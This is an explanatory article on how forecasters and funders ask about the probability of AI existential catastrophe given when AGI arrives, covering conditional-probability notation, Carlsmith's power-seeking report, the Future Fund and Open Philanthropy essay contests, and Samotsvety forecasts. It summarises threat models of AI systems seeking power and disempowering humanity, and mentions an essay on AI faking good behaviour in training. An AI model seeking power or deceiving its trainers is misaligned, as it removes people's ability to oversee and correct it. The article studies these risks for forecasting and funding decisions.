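# How to ask forecasters about AI catastrophe risk given the date advanced AI arrives

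## What does a question about AI risk given an arrival date ask for?

Questions about AI risk given an arrival date involve uncertainty about both when AI will reach some advanced level and whether a catastrophe will follow. In a typical question, the forecaster supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 and estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at about human cost or less, though each question has its own definition. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

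Philanthropic funders, researchers and forecasting websites have worded such questions differently. Some questions name a cutoff year and treat every earlier arrival alike. Others split the future into ranges of years, or ask for the risk as a continuous function of the arrival date. The practice is recent, and Eli Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, remarked that many surveys had covered the chance of AI catastrophe or the date of advanced AI, but that he knew of none on how the risk varies with the date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly said that researchers had put a good deal of effort into predicting the date and apparently far less into how the date affects the risk.

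### Degrees of belief

AGI has no track record from which to calculate frequencies, so forecasters' answers are subjective probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains these as degrees of confidence and describes a classic way to measure them. A person's degree of belief in an event is 15% if they would either buy or sell, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. When Nick Beckstead announced an AI prize contest for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, in 2022, he similarly described his own probabilities as odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet. He said they were not based on detailed models with strong empirical confirmation.

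Someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect if they win. One solution is to use the price that a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not any bet takes place. These prices still have to obey the rules of probability, or an opponent can arrange a set of bets on which the person loses money whatever happens. Probabilities that obey these rules are called coherent.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The standard definition makes it a ratio:

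P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

The chance that a die lands on 1, given that it lands on an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or one third.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. AGI arrives by 2070 in 50 of them, and 9 of those 50 end in existential catastrophe. Her conditional risk is 9/50, or 18%, while her probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and catastrophe follows is 9%. The 18% doesn't show how likely she thinks AGI is by 2070. A colleague who thinks it very unlikely could give the same 18%, because he too considers only the futures in which AGI arrives by then.

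A question about risk "given" an arrival date treats the date as evidence. The forecaster should consider everything the date suggests about the world, not just the effects of AI arriving then. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives an example. If each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI comes late, and the rise from human-level AI to something far more capable is also slower. A forecaster told to suppose arrival in 2045 should therefore consider a slow rise more likely, and count whatever safety that brings. A government that held up AI projects until 2045 would not necessarily gain the same safety, because the delay would not make the improvements any harder.

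### Notation, and the identity that links the numbers

Let T be the arrival date, when AI first meets the question's definition of AGI or transformative AI (a looser term for AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution). If that doesn't happen, T is "never". Let D be an existential catastrophe of the kind the question covers.

A forecaster's probabilities for all the values of T make up an arrival distribution. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives one with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. Beckstead described his as roughly a trapezoid from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail afterwards.

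Four different quantities can pass for "the risk from AI" in conversation:

- P(D by year h) is the fixed-horizon risk, the probability of catastrophe by a stated year whether or not AGI has arrived. Toby Ord's figure of about 10% for unaligned AI in the twenty-first century, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), belongs here.
- P(D | T ≤ c) is the risk given a fixed cutoff: AGI arrives in year c or at any time before it.
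- P(D | a < T ≤ b) is the risk given a year bucket: AGI arrives after year a and no later than year b.
- r(t) = P(D | T = t) is the risk curve, which gives a conditional risk for each arrival date t.

If T can fall at any instant, the probability that it falls at exactly t is zero, so the ratio above would have a zero denominator. Mathematicians avoid this by using a short interval around t and letting it shrink, but a single year is narrow enough for a forecaster.

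The forecaster with 100 futures can fill in all of this. Suppose she sorts them by arrival date as follows.

| Arrival date | Futures | Futures with catastrophe | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 2041 to 2070 | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| After 2070, or never | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Her overall risk is 11 futures in 100. She can reach the same figure from the percentages, by multiplying each conditional risk by the probability of its bucket and adding up:

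P(D) = Σ P(D | T in bucket i) × P(T in bucket i)

which here is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.11.

The identity holds only if the buckets do not overlap and leave no gap, and so "never" needs a place among them. If she forgot the last row she would report 9%. With a risk curve, an integral replaces most of the sum. Where f(t) is the density of the arrival distribution,

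P(D) = ∫ r(t) f(t) dt + P(D | never) × P(never).

Her fixed-horizon risk is different again. Suppose that of the 9 catastrophes that follow arrival by 2070, 7 happen by 2070 and 2 happen later, and that no other future contains a catastrophe by 2070. Her risk of catastrophe by 2070 is then 7%, while her risk given AGI by 2070 is still 18%.

### The parts of a question

A question of this type has six parts: the condition, the date, the outcome, the outcome deadline, the cause, and what the forecaster should assume about events before arrival. If the question's writer leaves a part unspecified, each forecaster fills it in separately. For example, Open Philanthropy (2023), the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked entrants in an essay contest to suppose that someone develops AGI by 2070, and then estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system.

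The condition is that AGI has been developed, so its meaning depends on how AGI is defined. Open Philanthropy meant roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or below. Ord means AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Forethought dates its scenarios by the full automation of AI research and development. Vague thresholds cause more trouble as AI approaches them. Ord cites an argument published in *Nature* in February 2026 that frontier systems already count as AGI. He sets the bar somewhat higher, but anyone persuaded by that argument would have to treat the condition as already met.

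The date is "by 2070". It has an end and no beginning, so arrival in 2030 satisfies it as well as arrival in 2069.

The outcome is an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered with its prospects intact.

Open Philanthropy's question sets a deadline of 2070 for the arrival of AGI but no deadline for the catastrophe. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2065 and a loss of control in 2090 should therefore count that scenario in her probability. If the question required both events by 2070, she would have to exclude it, and her probability would fall without any change in her beliefs.

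The question covers only catastrophes caused by loss of control, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back. A dictator using obedient AI to seize permanent power would not count. This restriction can halve the estimate. One entry to the contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimated about a 6% chance of catastrophe from loss of control and about a 12% chance of existential catastrophe from anything related to AGI, both given AGI by 2070.

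The contest question does not specify what happens before AGI arrives. Its condition that AGI arrives by 2070 does rule out futures in which a war or pandemic first wipes out the people who would build it, so the forecaster should exclude those. She has to judge the rest herself, including how much safety research takes place and how governments behave, and these judgements can change her answer a lot. The 10% in *The Precipice* already allows for a serious effort to reduce the risk, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that without such an effort the figure would probably be far higher. Two people who answer 10% and 40% may therefore agree about the technology and differ only over how much work will have gone into making it safe.

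### Why funders and researchers ask

AI safety work can take anywhere from months to a decade to have an effect. Forethought notes that outreach to high school and college students is worth much less if AI research is automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, while detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now are worth most in the early case. The probability distribution over arrival dates can, on its own, help people choose between projects. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real influence and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so a book project keeps 80% of its value.

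This arithmetic values a late arrival and an early one equally, as long as the work is finished in time. A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier shows how the choice can change when those values differ. In its example, a person could start a two-year master's degree in January 2027 and have 40% more impact in each year afterwards. Judged only by the probability that AI arrives in each four-year period, taking the degree is slightly better. The author then roughly estimates when the most important decisions about AI will be made, putting 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later, which favours the degree more strongly. Finally, the author triples the weight of the years before 2029, because few people are working on the problem yet and efforts can target known companies and techniques, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. The shares become about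 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and skipping the degree becomes the better choice. That result depends on the multipliers, which the author concedes may be quite wrong.

The risk given an arrival date limits how much risk a project aimed at that date can remove. In the table of 100 futures, the risk is 4% if advanced AI arrives after 2070 or never, so a project aimed at those futures can remove at most 4 percentage points. For arrival by 2040, the limit is 30 points. A higher limit doesn't mean that people can actually remove more risk. Forethought doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before an arrival in 2027, and it thinks the best target for their money is closer to 2035, even though it thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably higher if AI arrives early. For people who want to improve the future that follows a safe arrival, the same conditional risks favor aiming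 at late arrival, because their work counts only if humanity avoids takeover, which is more likely if AI arrives late.

Anyone weighing a delay to AI needs to know how large the risk is and how much each year of delay would itself change it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes a guess that each further year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligent AI by about 1 percentage point. If so, waiting reduces total risk as long as all other existential risks together add less than 1 point a year. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 of a point a year, so the argument for haste has to rest on other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology.

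Asking about risk given AGI's arrival also helps sort out disagreements. Suppose two people both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, and neither sees any risk without AGI. One gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. The other gives 20% and 50%. A breakthrough in AI capabilities should alarm the second person far more than the first, because it bears on her low estimate that AGI will arrive. The two would also fund different research. Open Philanthropy separated the two probabilities by asking about the arrival of AGI in one question and about the danger in another.

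Most questions that tie the danger to a date follow one of three formats.

| Format | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | P(D \| T ≤ c) | Open Philanthropy: risk of catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 |
| Year bucket | P(D \| a < T ≤ b) | Lifland: risk of catastrophe from AI, given AGI between 2030 and 2040 |
| Risk curve | r(t) | *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*: 50% for superintelligent AI in 2022, falling by about 1 point for each year of later arrival |

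## How did two essay contests come to ask about 2043 and 2070?

The year 2070 came from Joseph Carlsmith's (2021) report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examined the worry that people will build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, and that humanity will permanently lose control to them. Carlsmith placed every step of the argument before 2070 because he wanted to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether the claims come true. He noted that his main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving in any particular period.

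The Future Fund used the same year, 2070, in its 2022 prize contest, and Open Philanthropy kept it for a second contest in 2023. Both contests also asked about 2043, which was about twenty years away.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities.

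| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
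| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% in the first row from his own forecast of AI progress, not from the report's arguments. That forecast drew on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he invited readers with different forecasts to use their own number. The 40% in the fifth row reflects the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of everything.

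He was wary of multiplying the premises' probabilities. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the premises as more independent than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, he would have added a percentage point or two to the 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen to more than 10%.

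The original 5% is the probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070 *and* that a catastrophe follows by 2070. Dividing by the first premise gives the risk on condition that the systems arrive:

P(D by 2070 | APS systems feasible by 2070) = 0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 0.079

That is about 8%. But feasibility is a weak criterion for arrival. If arrival also requires strong incentives to build the systems, we divide by 52% instead and get about 10%.

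### The Future Fund prize

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI. They thought outsiders had given those assumptions too little scrutiny, and that a correction could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. For each of three propositions, they gave their current position and the probabilities at which they would pay a prize.

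| Proposition | Current position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

An analysis that moved a probability to either threshold would earn $500,000. On the first two propositions, an analysis that moved the probability below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. An essay that became the standard reference on a question would earn $200,000, as would the standard critique of the fund's position. AGI meant AI systems that change the world as profoundly as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

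According to a footnote, the positions were Beckstead's subjective probabilities, not necessarily those of his team or its funders. He reached the 20% by blending several rough models, one of which gave 8% for AGI by 2036, and he discussed that figure as the chance of AGI in the next 20 years. He gave no reason for choosing 2070, but he referred readers to Carlsmith's report for that proposition. He found the report's probabilities pretty reasonable, though he thought its total was perhaps somewhat low.

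Beckstead's 15% is close to what Carlsmith's later total implies. In a comment on the announcement, Greg Colbourn divided that total, more than 10%, by a 65% chance of arrival and got more than 15%. His calculation assumes that Carlsmith kept the 65% when he raised the total, but Carlsmith's note doesn't restate the premises. If Carlsmith had also raised the chance of arrival to 80%, the result would be more than 12.5%. Beckstead's proposition also set no deadline for the catastrophe, so it covers disasters after 2070 that Carlsmith's total leaves out.

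To check its own judgement, the fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, review some of the entries separately. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, it could recommend an award of $200,000 or more.

The contest was due to close on December 23, 2022. In November, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that entrants were very unlikely to receive prizes.

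### Samotsvety's answers

The FTX Foundation also put the three questions to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. Eleven members answered. Many people who work on AI risk belong to the effective altruism movement. To reduce concern about shared bias, the group published a separate figure for the five respondents who had not been closely involved in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

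| Question | Beckstead | All 11 forecasters | The five newcomers to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI in the next 20 years | 20% | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Samotsvety's 38% is above 35%, the threshold at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an argument that persuaded Beckstead. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because Samotsvety counted any existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Beckstead counted only those from loss of control.

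To combine the answers, the group dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the other nine. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If three forecasters give 10%, 25% and 50%, their odds are 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The product is 1/27, and its cube root is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. A plain average would give 28%. A forecast very close to zero lowers the geometric mean far more than it lowers an average, and dropping the extremes keeps one very confident person from dominating the result.

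The forecasts behind the 38% ranged from 4% to 98%, even though most of the forecasters had at least read or skimmed Carlsmith's report and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Samotsvety published no reasons for the forecasts, so a reader can't tell whether the member at 98% expected AGI very soon or thought it would be just as deadly in 2069.

### The Open Philanthropy contest

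*Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Jason Schukraft, 2022) promised a replacement contest, with less money and different judges, ten days after a reader first asked whether the Future Fund would still judge the entries. Schukraft did not want the work people had already put into their entries to go to waste. Colbourn asked whether the new contest could reflect how the danger depends on the year transformative AI arrives, and suggested asking for the probability of doom given arrival in a particular year.

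The contest did not take this up. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, launched it on March 10 with two questions:

1. What is the probability that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043?
2. Supposing that AGI arrives by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system?

The Future Fund's question about 2100 was no longer included. The organisers used AGI to mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They acknowledged that the concept is hard to define and welcomed essays about related ideas such as transformative AI or human-level AI.

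The judges were a panel of Open Philanthropy employees. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their conditional probabilities of catastrophe from about 5% to about 50%. The ends of the first range roughly match the Future Fund's two thresholds for 2043, either of which would have earned $500,000 for anyone who persuaded Beckstead to adopt it.

There were no thresholds this time. Judges gave 67% of the weight to new considerations that changed their beliefs about the arrival or danger of AGI, and 33% to clarifying the underlying concepts. An essay could also succeed by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution without changing the central estimate.

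The contest drew 135 entries. Six winners shared $225,000, which Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) dates to August 2023. Ted Sanders, a losing entrant, counted five winning essays about risk and one about the date advanced AI arrives.

The essay on when advanced AI will arrive, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, shared first prize. It started from the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know, and argued from interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years.

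Quintin Pope took the other first prize for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI capabilities that outpaces safety measures. One second prize went to David Wheaton, who estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will by default fake good behaviour in training. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other with estimates of catastrophe risk based on classes of comparable events. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates won another for modelling the uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk.

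Most of these essays argue for less concern, and one reader asked how far they had moved Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, replied that he wouldn't say the entries had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their own position, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. In some cases they had rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He thought a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. He gave no figures for any change in the judges' probabilities, and the judges didn't choose winners by how much they agreed with them, so the list of winners is poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy came to believe.

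Readers also disputed the methods of the winning essays. Bates had combined survey answers using the geometric mean of odds, as Samotsvety did. Sanders objected that a single answer of 0% would make the combined result 0%. Jaime Sevilla replied that nobody who answers 0% is taking the question seriously, and that the method has the best record for predicting complex events. He thought the main error was that Bates had treated forecasts for successive stages as independent, instead of working out each person's total and then combining the totals.

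### The probability that neither contest asked for

Calculating an overall risk from the risk given AGI by 2070 requires the probability of AGI by 2070. Carlsmith's first premise gave a probability of this kind, 65%. Both contests kept his 2070 date but left out that probability.

The Future Fund asked about dates on either side of 2070, so Beckstead's probability for 2070 must lie between his 20% for 2043 and his 60% for 2100. That leaves the overall risk from AGI by 2070 between 3% and 9%. Open Philanthropy asked only about 2043, so a judge who gave 10% for that date could give any figure from 10% up for 2070. The published ranges don't resolve this uncertainty, because they don't show which answers came from the same judge. The judge who gave 45% for 2043 might have put the risk at 5% or at 50%.

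The rules also separated the two subjects by requiring each essay to target only one question. An entrant who thought early AGI would be much more dangerous than late AGI had to express that view in the second question, as a single probability covering every arrival date up to 2070.

The entrants who put the risk at about 6% from loss of control and about 12% from all AGI-related causes had to borrow the missing number. They started from forecasts of AI catastrophe on the website Metaculus, none of which assumed AGI by 2070. To add that condition they turned to a model of AI progress by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a probability of more than 65% that AGI would arrive in time. They arrived at a 26% chance of some AGI-related catastrophe given AGI by 2070, including catastrophes from which humanity recovers. Of all such catastrophes, they judged that 22% would be existential and come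 from loss of control, and that 23% would be existential and have other causes:

- loss of control: 0.26 × 0.22 ≈ 0.057
- other causes: 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.060

A result of 26% after dividing by 65% implies a starting figure of about 17%. If the entrants had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 50%, the 17% would have become 34%, and their estimate of the risk from loss of control would have risen to about 7.4%. If they had put the chance at 80%, that estimate would have fallen to about 4.6%. So their estimate of how dangerous AGI is depends on a belief about timing that they were never asked to state. The division is also exact only if every catastrophe counted in the 17% follows AGI that arrives by 2070.

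### Paying people to change the judges' minds

Beckstead saw that his prizes would encourage people to hold views different from his own. He thought this was hard to avoid, because he wanted information that would change the fund's decisions, and that meant changing its beliefs. People who agreed with him could still try for the $200,000 prize for a standard reference.

A commenter called Pablo pointed out that a good argument for the current estimates can also change decisions. A funder that becomes surer of its view has less reason to wait for better information, and might give away more of its money now. He suggested paying for essays that made the estimates more resilient, as well as those that moved them. Beckstead replied that this would complicate the contest and be hard to explain. He also thought the best arguments for quite different views would test the fund's position well enough.

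Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of Samotsvety, noted that the thresholds also gave entrants who knew arguments on both sides a reason to publish only one of them. If one argument would move Beckstead from 15% to 35% and a second would bring him back to 20%, an essay with only the first would win $500,000, while an honest essay with both could win only one of the smaller prizes. Prizes could also depend on the order of the entries, if two essays each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold and only the second took him past it. Sempere proposed paying in proportion to how far each essay shifted the probability, so that entrants could present both sides and earn something for each shift.

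Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that small shifts are worth very little to a funder. In his example, a funder thinks short and long timelines equally likely and divides its money evenly between them. If a new argument raises its probability of short timelines to 51%, it moves 1% of its spending, and that money does about 1% more good than before, so the gain is about 1% of 1%. A shift ten times as large moves ten times as much money and improves its use ten times as much, so it is about a hundred times as valuable. Lukas Finnveden noted that this example assumes a particular pattern of diminishing returns, though he expected the general point to hold more widely. Cotton-Barratt's argument fits Beckstead's stated reason for rewarding large changes, that they have clearer consequences for the fund's work and are easier to recognise. Sempere accepted that large shifts may be worth much more, but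 still thought that paying for information gives entrants fewer odd incentives than paying for changed minds.

Measured in odds, the thresholds also favoured sceptics. To win $500,000 on the conditional risk, an entrant had to cut Beckstead's odds by a factor of about 2.3, to 7%, or raise them by a factor of about 3.1, to 35%. For $1.5 million, the factors were about 5.7 downwards and 17 upwards. The thresholds for AGI by 2043 favoured sceptics as well.

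Prize money can also change what entrants believe. Jay Bailey expected it to tempt him towards probabilities outside the thresholds, and recommended that people settle on their own answers before looking at the fund's. An entrant who goes by porby noticed an incentive to withhold information until a later prize so that the submission would look more novel, but he published anyway. He said he would almost certainly not have written his Future Fund entry without a financial incentive, and that it took no time from his other safety work, so in his case the prize produced extra research.

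Entrants who wanted to persuade Beckstead had trouble finding out which of his beliefs to attack. Oliver Habryka started writing a case for higher risk but got stuck, because he suspected that Beckstead had already read most of the same arguments and didn't know where they disagreed. Beckstead directed him back to Carlsmith's premises and asked how their probabilities should differ. Yonatan Cale worried that if nobody won, the fund might take this as strong evidence that it was right, when the entrants had merely argued against views it didn't hold.

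Open Philanthropy dealt with some of these problems. It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs, and it promised to award all six prizes. The philosopher David Thorstad also asked for outside judges, arguing that effective altruists hold strong and unusual views about AI, but Open Philanthropy rejected the idea. The organiser shared his concern about groupthink but replied that the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and that an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view.

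This left entrants guessing how far their estimates could safely differ from the judges'. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities, for steps such as inventing the algorithms, building enough chips and avoiding a major war, and got 0.4%. The lowest estimate among the judges was about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders remarked that telling the judges they were wrong might be a poor way to win an essay contest, and they did not win. Carlsmith had warned that multiplying many probabilities, as they did, almost always gives a small number, and they discussed this objection in their paper.

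The contest also had no obvious place for corrections of other people's arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates but never thought to enter it. After that essay shared first prize, he wrote that he regretted not entering the rebuttal.

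## What does one answer to a fixed-cutoff question contain?

Beckstead's 15% for the Future Fund covered every future in which AGI arrives by 2070, whether in 2025 or in 2069. An answer like this is an average of the risks at all those dates, and the dates that the forecaster thinks likelier count for more. For a cutoff year c,

P(D | T ≤ c) = ∫ r(t) f(t) dt / P(T ≤ c),

where the integral runs over every date up to c, and r(t) and f(t) are again the risk curve and the density of the arrival distribution. Dividing by P(T ≤ c) makes the weights add up to one.

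The forecaster with 100 futures puts a weight of 20/50 on arrival by 2040 and 30/50 on arrival from 2041 to 2070, so her 18% is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%.

Halving all her arrival probabilities would not change her answer, because only the relative likelihood of the dates before the cutoff matters. In forecasts collected by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 74% chance by 2100, while Ajeya Cotra gave 15% and 97%. Epoch AI filled some gaps in its collection by fitting curves. The researchers were much less sure that AGI would arrive this century, but in both forecasts about 16% of the chance of arrival by 2100 falls before 2030. If Cotra and the researchers agreed on the risk from AGI that arrives before 2030 and on the risk from AGI that arrives later, they would give almost the same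 answer about the risk if AGI arrives by 2100.

### What Beckstead's 15% leaves open

Beckstead and colleagues published enough about his arrival distribution to estimate the weights behind his answer. Suppose the density of his trapezoid falls in a straight line from September 2022, when he wrote, to half its starting height in 2100. Spreading his 60% for 2100 over those 77.3 years gives an average of about 0.78% a year, so the density starts near 1.04% a year and ends near 0.52%. The total is about 20% by 2043, which matches the figure he stated separately, and about 41% by 2070.

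Arrivals before 2043 therefore make up 20/41, or about 49%, of arrivals by 2070, and his answer has to satisfy

0.49 × (risk if AGI arrives before 2043) + 0.51 × (risk if it arrives from 2043 to 2070) = 15%.

Many pairs of risks do.

| Risk if AGI arrives before 2043 | Risk if AGI arrives from 2043 to 2070 | Answer for "by 2070" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.4% | 15% |
| 5% | 24.6% | 15% |
| 15% | 15% | 15% |
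| 25% | 5.4% | 15% |
| 30.6% | 0% | 15% |

The early risk could be anything from 0 to about 31%. If it were higher, the later risk would have to be negative. Someone who thinks early AGI is harmless and late AGI very dangerous can give the same 15% as someone who thinks the reverse.

The limits are even looser for a shorter period. Under the trapezoid, the probability of arrival before 2030 is about 7%, which is about 18% of the total probability of arrival by 2070. Beckstead could have put the risk from AGI arriving in the 2020s at more than 80% and still answered 15%, if he thought AGI arriving later posed almost no risk.

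### How the answer changes when arrival forecasts move

Take the fourth row of the table, with a risk of 25% before 2043 and 5.4% afterwards. Suppose an essay about timing convinces Beckstead that AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, which was one of his prize thresholds, and a 56% chance by 2070. The early dates now have 80% of the weight, and his answer to the risk question becomes

0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 5.4% ≈ 21%.

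He hasn't changed his mind about how dangerous AGI would be at any date. Someone who saw only the two answers, 15% and 21%, could easily conclude that he had.

The same essay could also lower his answer. With the second row's risks, 5% if AGI arrives early and 24.6% if it arrives late, raising his probability of early arrival to 80% lowers his answer from 15% to about 9%. If the risk is 15% in both periods, his answer stays at 15%. An argument that AGI is near may also change a forecaster's view of the danger, for example by implying that AI will improve quickly after it arrives. A single answer then combines the change in timing with the change in risk.

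Arrival forecasts have moved a good deal since 2022. In October 2026, Metaculus' long-running public question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of November 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. In 2022, according to Epoch AI, the site's median for AGI was 2039, with a 63% probability of arrival by 2050 and 83% by 2100.

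Neither forecast includes figures for 2043 or 2070, so the ones here are rough estimates from a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years from now) drawn through the nearest published points. The last column uses the same risks in every row, 25% if advanced AI arrives before 2043 and 5.4% if it arrives between then and 2070.

| Arrival forecast | AGI by 2043 | AGI by 2070 | Weight on dates before 2043 | Answer for "by 2070" |
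|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, September 2022 | 20% | 41% | 49% | 15% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | about 55% | about 75% | just under 75% | about 20% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | about 85% | about 96% | just under 90% | about 23% |

The last row doesn't depend much on the choice of curve. Three quarters of the probability falls before the end of October 2036, so the early dates must have at least 75% of the weight.

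Splitting the dates only at 2043 also hides shifts among the earlier dates. Half of the probability Beckstead gives to arrival by 2070 falls before about 2044. That halfway date was about 2033 in the 2022 Metaculus forecast and is November 2030 at the latest in the October 2026 forecast. A forecaster who thinks the risk falls steeply during the 2030s would therefore change her answer by more than the table suggests. For anyone who accepts the current Metaculus forecast, a question about "AGI by 2070" is now largely about the next ten years rather than several decades.

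The weights also depend on how the arriving technology is defined. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was February 2039, with a quarter of the probability after May 2058. That forecast, from only 156 people, puts roughly 70% of the weight before 2043, so with the same two risks the answer would be about 19%.

The weights also change as time passes without AGI. If Beckstead reaches 2030 without AGI and keeps the rest of his trapezoid, the remaining years before 2043 have less than 40% of the weight. If he still believes in 25% for arrival before 2043 and 5.4% for later arrival, his answer to the question he answered in 2022 falls to between 12% and 13%.

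### Agreement and disagreement between forecasters

Two people who give different answers may still agree about the danger for every possible arrival date. Samotsvety (2023) published individual arrival forecasts from eight members, and those labelled F1 and F4 show how this happens.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 36% | 3% | 78% |
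| F4 | 26% | 32% | 35% | 93% |

Samotsvety did not publish their risk at each date, so suppose that both of them put it at 40% for arrival by 2030, 20% for 2030 to 2050 and 5% for 2050 to 2100. Asked for the risk given AGI by 2100, they would answer:

- F1: (0.39 × 40% + 0.36 × 20% + 0.03 × 5%) / 0.78 ≈ 29%
- F4: (0.26 × 40% + 0.32 × 20% + 0.35 × 5%) / 0.93 ≈ 20%

F4 is more confident that AGI will arrive this century, but places more than a third of that probability after 2050, when both forecasters think the risk is low. Arguing about whether AI is dangerous would be a waste of their time.

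Now suppose F4 is more worried than F1 in every period, with risks of 60%, 30% and 6%. F4's answer becomes 29%, the same as F1's. If F4's risks are instead 50%, 25% and 6%, F4 is still more worried in every period but answers only 25%, so F1 looks more worried. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It occurs when two groups have different mixes of cases, and here the cases are arrival dates.

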